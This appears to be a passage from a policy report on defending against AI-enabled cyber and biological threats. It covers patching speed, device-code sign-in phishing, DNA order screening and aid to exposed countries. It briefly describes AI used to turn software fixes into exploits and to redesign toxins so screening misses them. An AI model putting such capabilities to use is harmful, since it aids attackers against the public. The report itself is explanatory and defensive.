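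Faster patching would give attackers less time to exploit known flaws. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of known flaws in internet-facing devices such as firewalls, and that fixes took a median of 32 days. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks within 48 hours. An attacker who worked that fast on a firewall fix would have about a month to use the attack.

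Deadlines seem to help organisations fix security flaws faster. Since 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a list of flaws that attackers are already using, and federal agencies have usually had two or three weeks to fix a new entry. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws, which is still far too slow, and 621 days to fix others. Some of this difference would exist without the list, because people hurry to fix flaws that attackers are using.

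The basic measures are cheap for a small organisation. Certification under Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which checks for measures such as prompt updates and properly configured firewalls, starts at about £320. The British government says certified organisations make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, but careful companies are more likely to apply, so certification cannot account for the whole difference. Hospitals and factories face much higher costs, because they may have to replace old machines or stop work while they update them.

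**Safer ways to sign in.** Patching would not have stopped the main technique in the Russian operation against Ukraine. The hackers started to sign in to a Microsoft account on their own device, which produced a short code. They then tricked the victim into entering the code on Microsoft's real website, which gave them access to the victim's account. An administrator can switch off this type of sign-in for everyone who doesn't need it. The change takes minutes, but someone first has to check which printers and meeting-room screens use this type of sign-in.

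Companies that make DNA can screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The software is available for free, so their main expense is paying experts to review suspicious orders. Many companies still screen badly. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

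AI can also help people get around DNA screening. Microsoft scientists used AI to redesign known toxins so that their DNA looked unfamiliar, and some screening programs missed many of them. The scientists then worked with the programs' makers for months to improve them, which is fast for a biological defence but slow compared with the release of new AI models. They reported in 2025 that the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

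A state weapons programme can buy its own DNA synthesiser or use samples it already has, so screening DNA orders mainly stops small groups. Screening would still make it harder for Russia or North Korea to secretly supply such a group through an ordinary commercial order.

**Help for exposed countries.** Ukraine shows how much preparation can achieve. A week before the invasion in 2022, its parliament allowed the government to store data on foreign cloud servers. Within weeks, officials had moved much of it abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. In April, Ukrainian defenders, with help from Microsoft and the Slovak company ESET, stopped the attack on the power grid before it caused a blackout. By late 2022, Microsoft valued its free help to Ukraine, including help for the following year, at more than $400 million, which is more support than most other countries could expect.

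Helping a country after a cyberattack costs less than helping it beforehand, but it also achieves less. Russian-speaking criminals crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and health service in spring 2022, and the United States announced $25 million for the country's cyber defences almost a year later. With the same money, the United States could have helped several countries check their most important systems before an attack.

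The Russian hackers in Anthropic's report also broke into a government technology authority in a North African country that Anthropic did not name. They took more than 300,000 national identity records and the commercial registry data of over half a million companies. States like this one may have no ally with a large cyber agency and no security team that works at night, so offering them help would protect people whom the controls on Russia have not protected.

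Governments can build cyber defences without an adversary's consent, but they still have to fund them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and the United States closed its main foreign aid agency, which had paid for cyber defence in Ukraine and elsewhere. Other governments and companies can replace some of that support, but training experienced staff takes years.
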